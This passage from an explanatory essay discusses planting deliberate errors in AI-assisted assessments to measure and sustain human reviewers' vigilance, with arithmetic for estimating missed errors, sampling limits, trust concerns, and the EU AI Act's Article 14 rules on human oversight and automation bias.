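Airport screeners search thousands of bags that contain no weapon, so their attention can easily drift. Many X-ray machines therefore occasionally insert an artificial image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag. The machine records whether the screener reports it, then tells her it was a test. Screeners find something more often than they otherwise would, and their managers learn how much they miss.

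An organisation could do the same with AI assessments. It might alter one step in every twentieth assessment, for example by deleting the statement that the second newspaper credited the first, and record whether the expert objects to the right step. It would then learn which types of error she misses. Ordinary work can't reveal this because nobody knows about the errors that got through.

Software testers use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain:

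real errors in total ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found

Reviewers who find 14 of 20 planted errors have found 70% of them. If they also find 7 real errors, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real errors in total, so about three remain. This estimate is too low if planted errors clash more obviously with the surrounding steps than real ones do.

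Twenty planted errors also give only a rough measure of skill. A reviewer who finds 14 has a detection rate of 70 per cent, but her long-run rate could plausibly be between 48 and 85 per cent. If one assessment in 20 contains a planted error, she would have to review 400 assessments to produce even that estimate. Pooling results across a team gives an estimate sooner, but only of the team's overall rate.

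Planting errors takes expert time and could damage trust between reviewers and managers, especially if managers use the results to rank people. A planted error must never reach a policymaker, so the software should store the original assessment separately and release only that version.

It is less certain that planted errors would keep analysts alert than that they can measure performance. Looking for a weapon in a picture is a different task from looking for a gap in an argument. In the experiment on checking emissions tables, showing people three wrong values at the start instead of three right ones made no meaningful difference to their later accuracy. Regular tests with immediate feedback might work better, but that needs a separate trial.

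### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls "automation bias".

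These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it excludes much intelligence analysis.

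Article 14 doesn't require providers to display reasoning steps, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider might try to satisfy its provision on automation bias with training and an on-screen warning. But the physicians in Pakistan had completed a course on AI, and their diagnoses still got worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.
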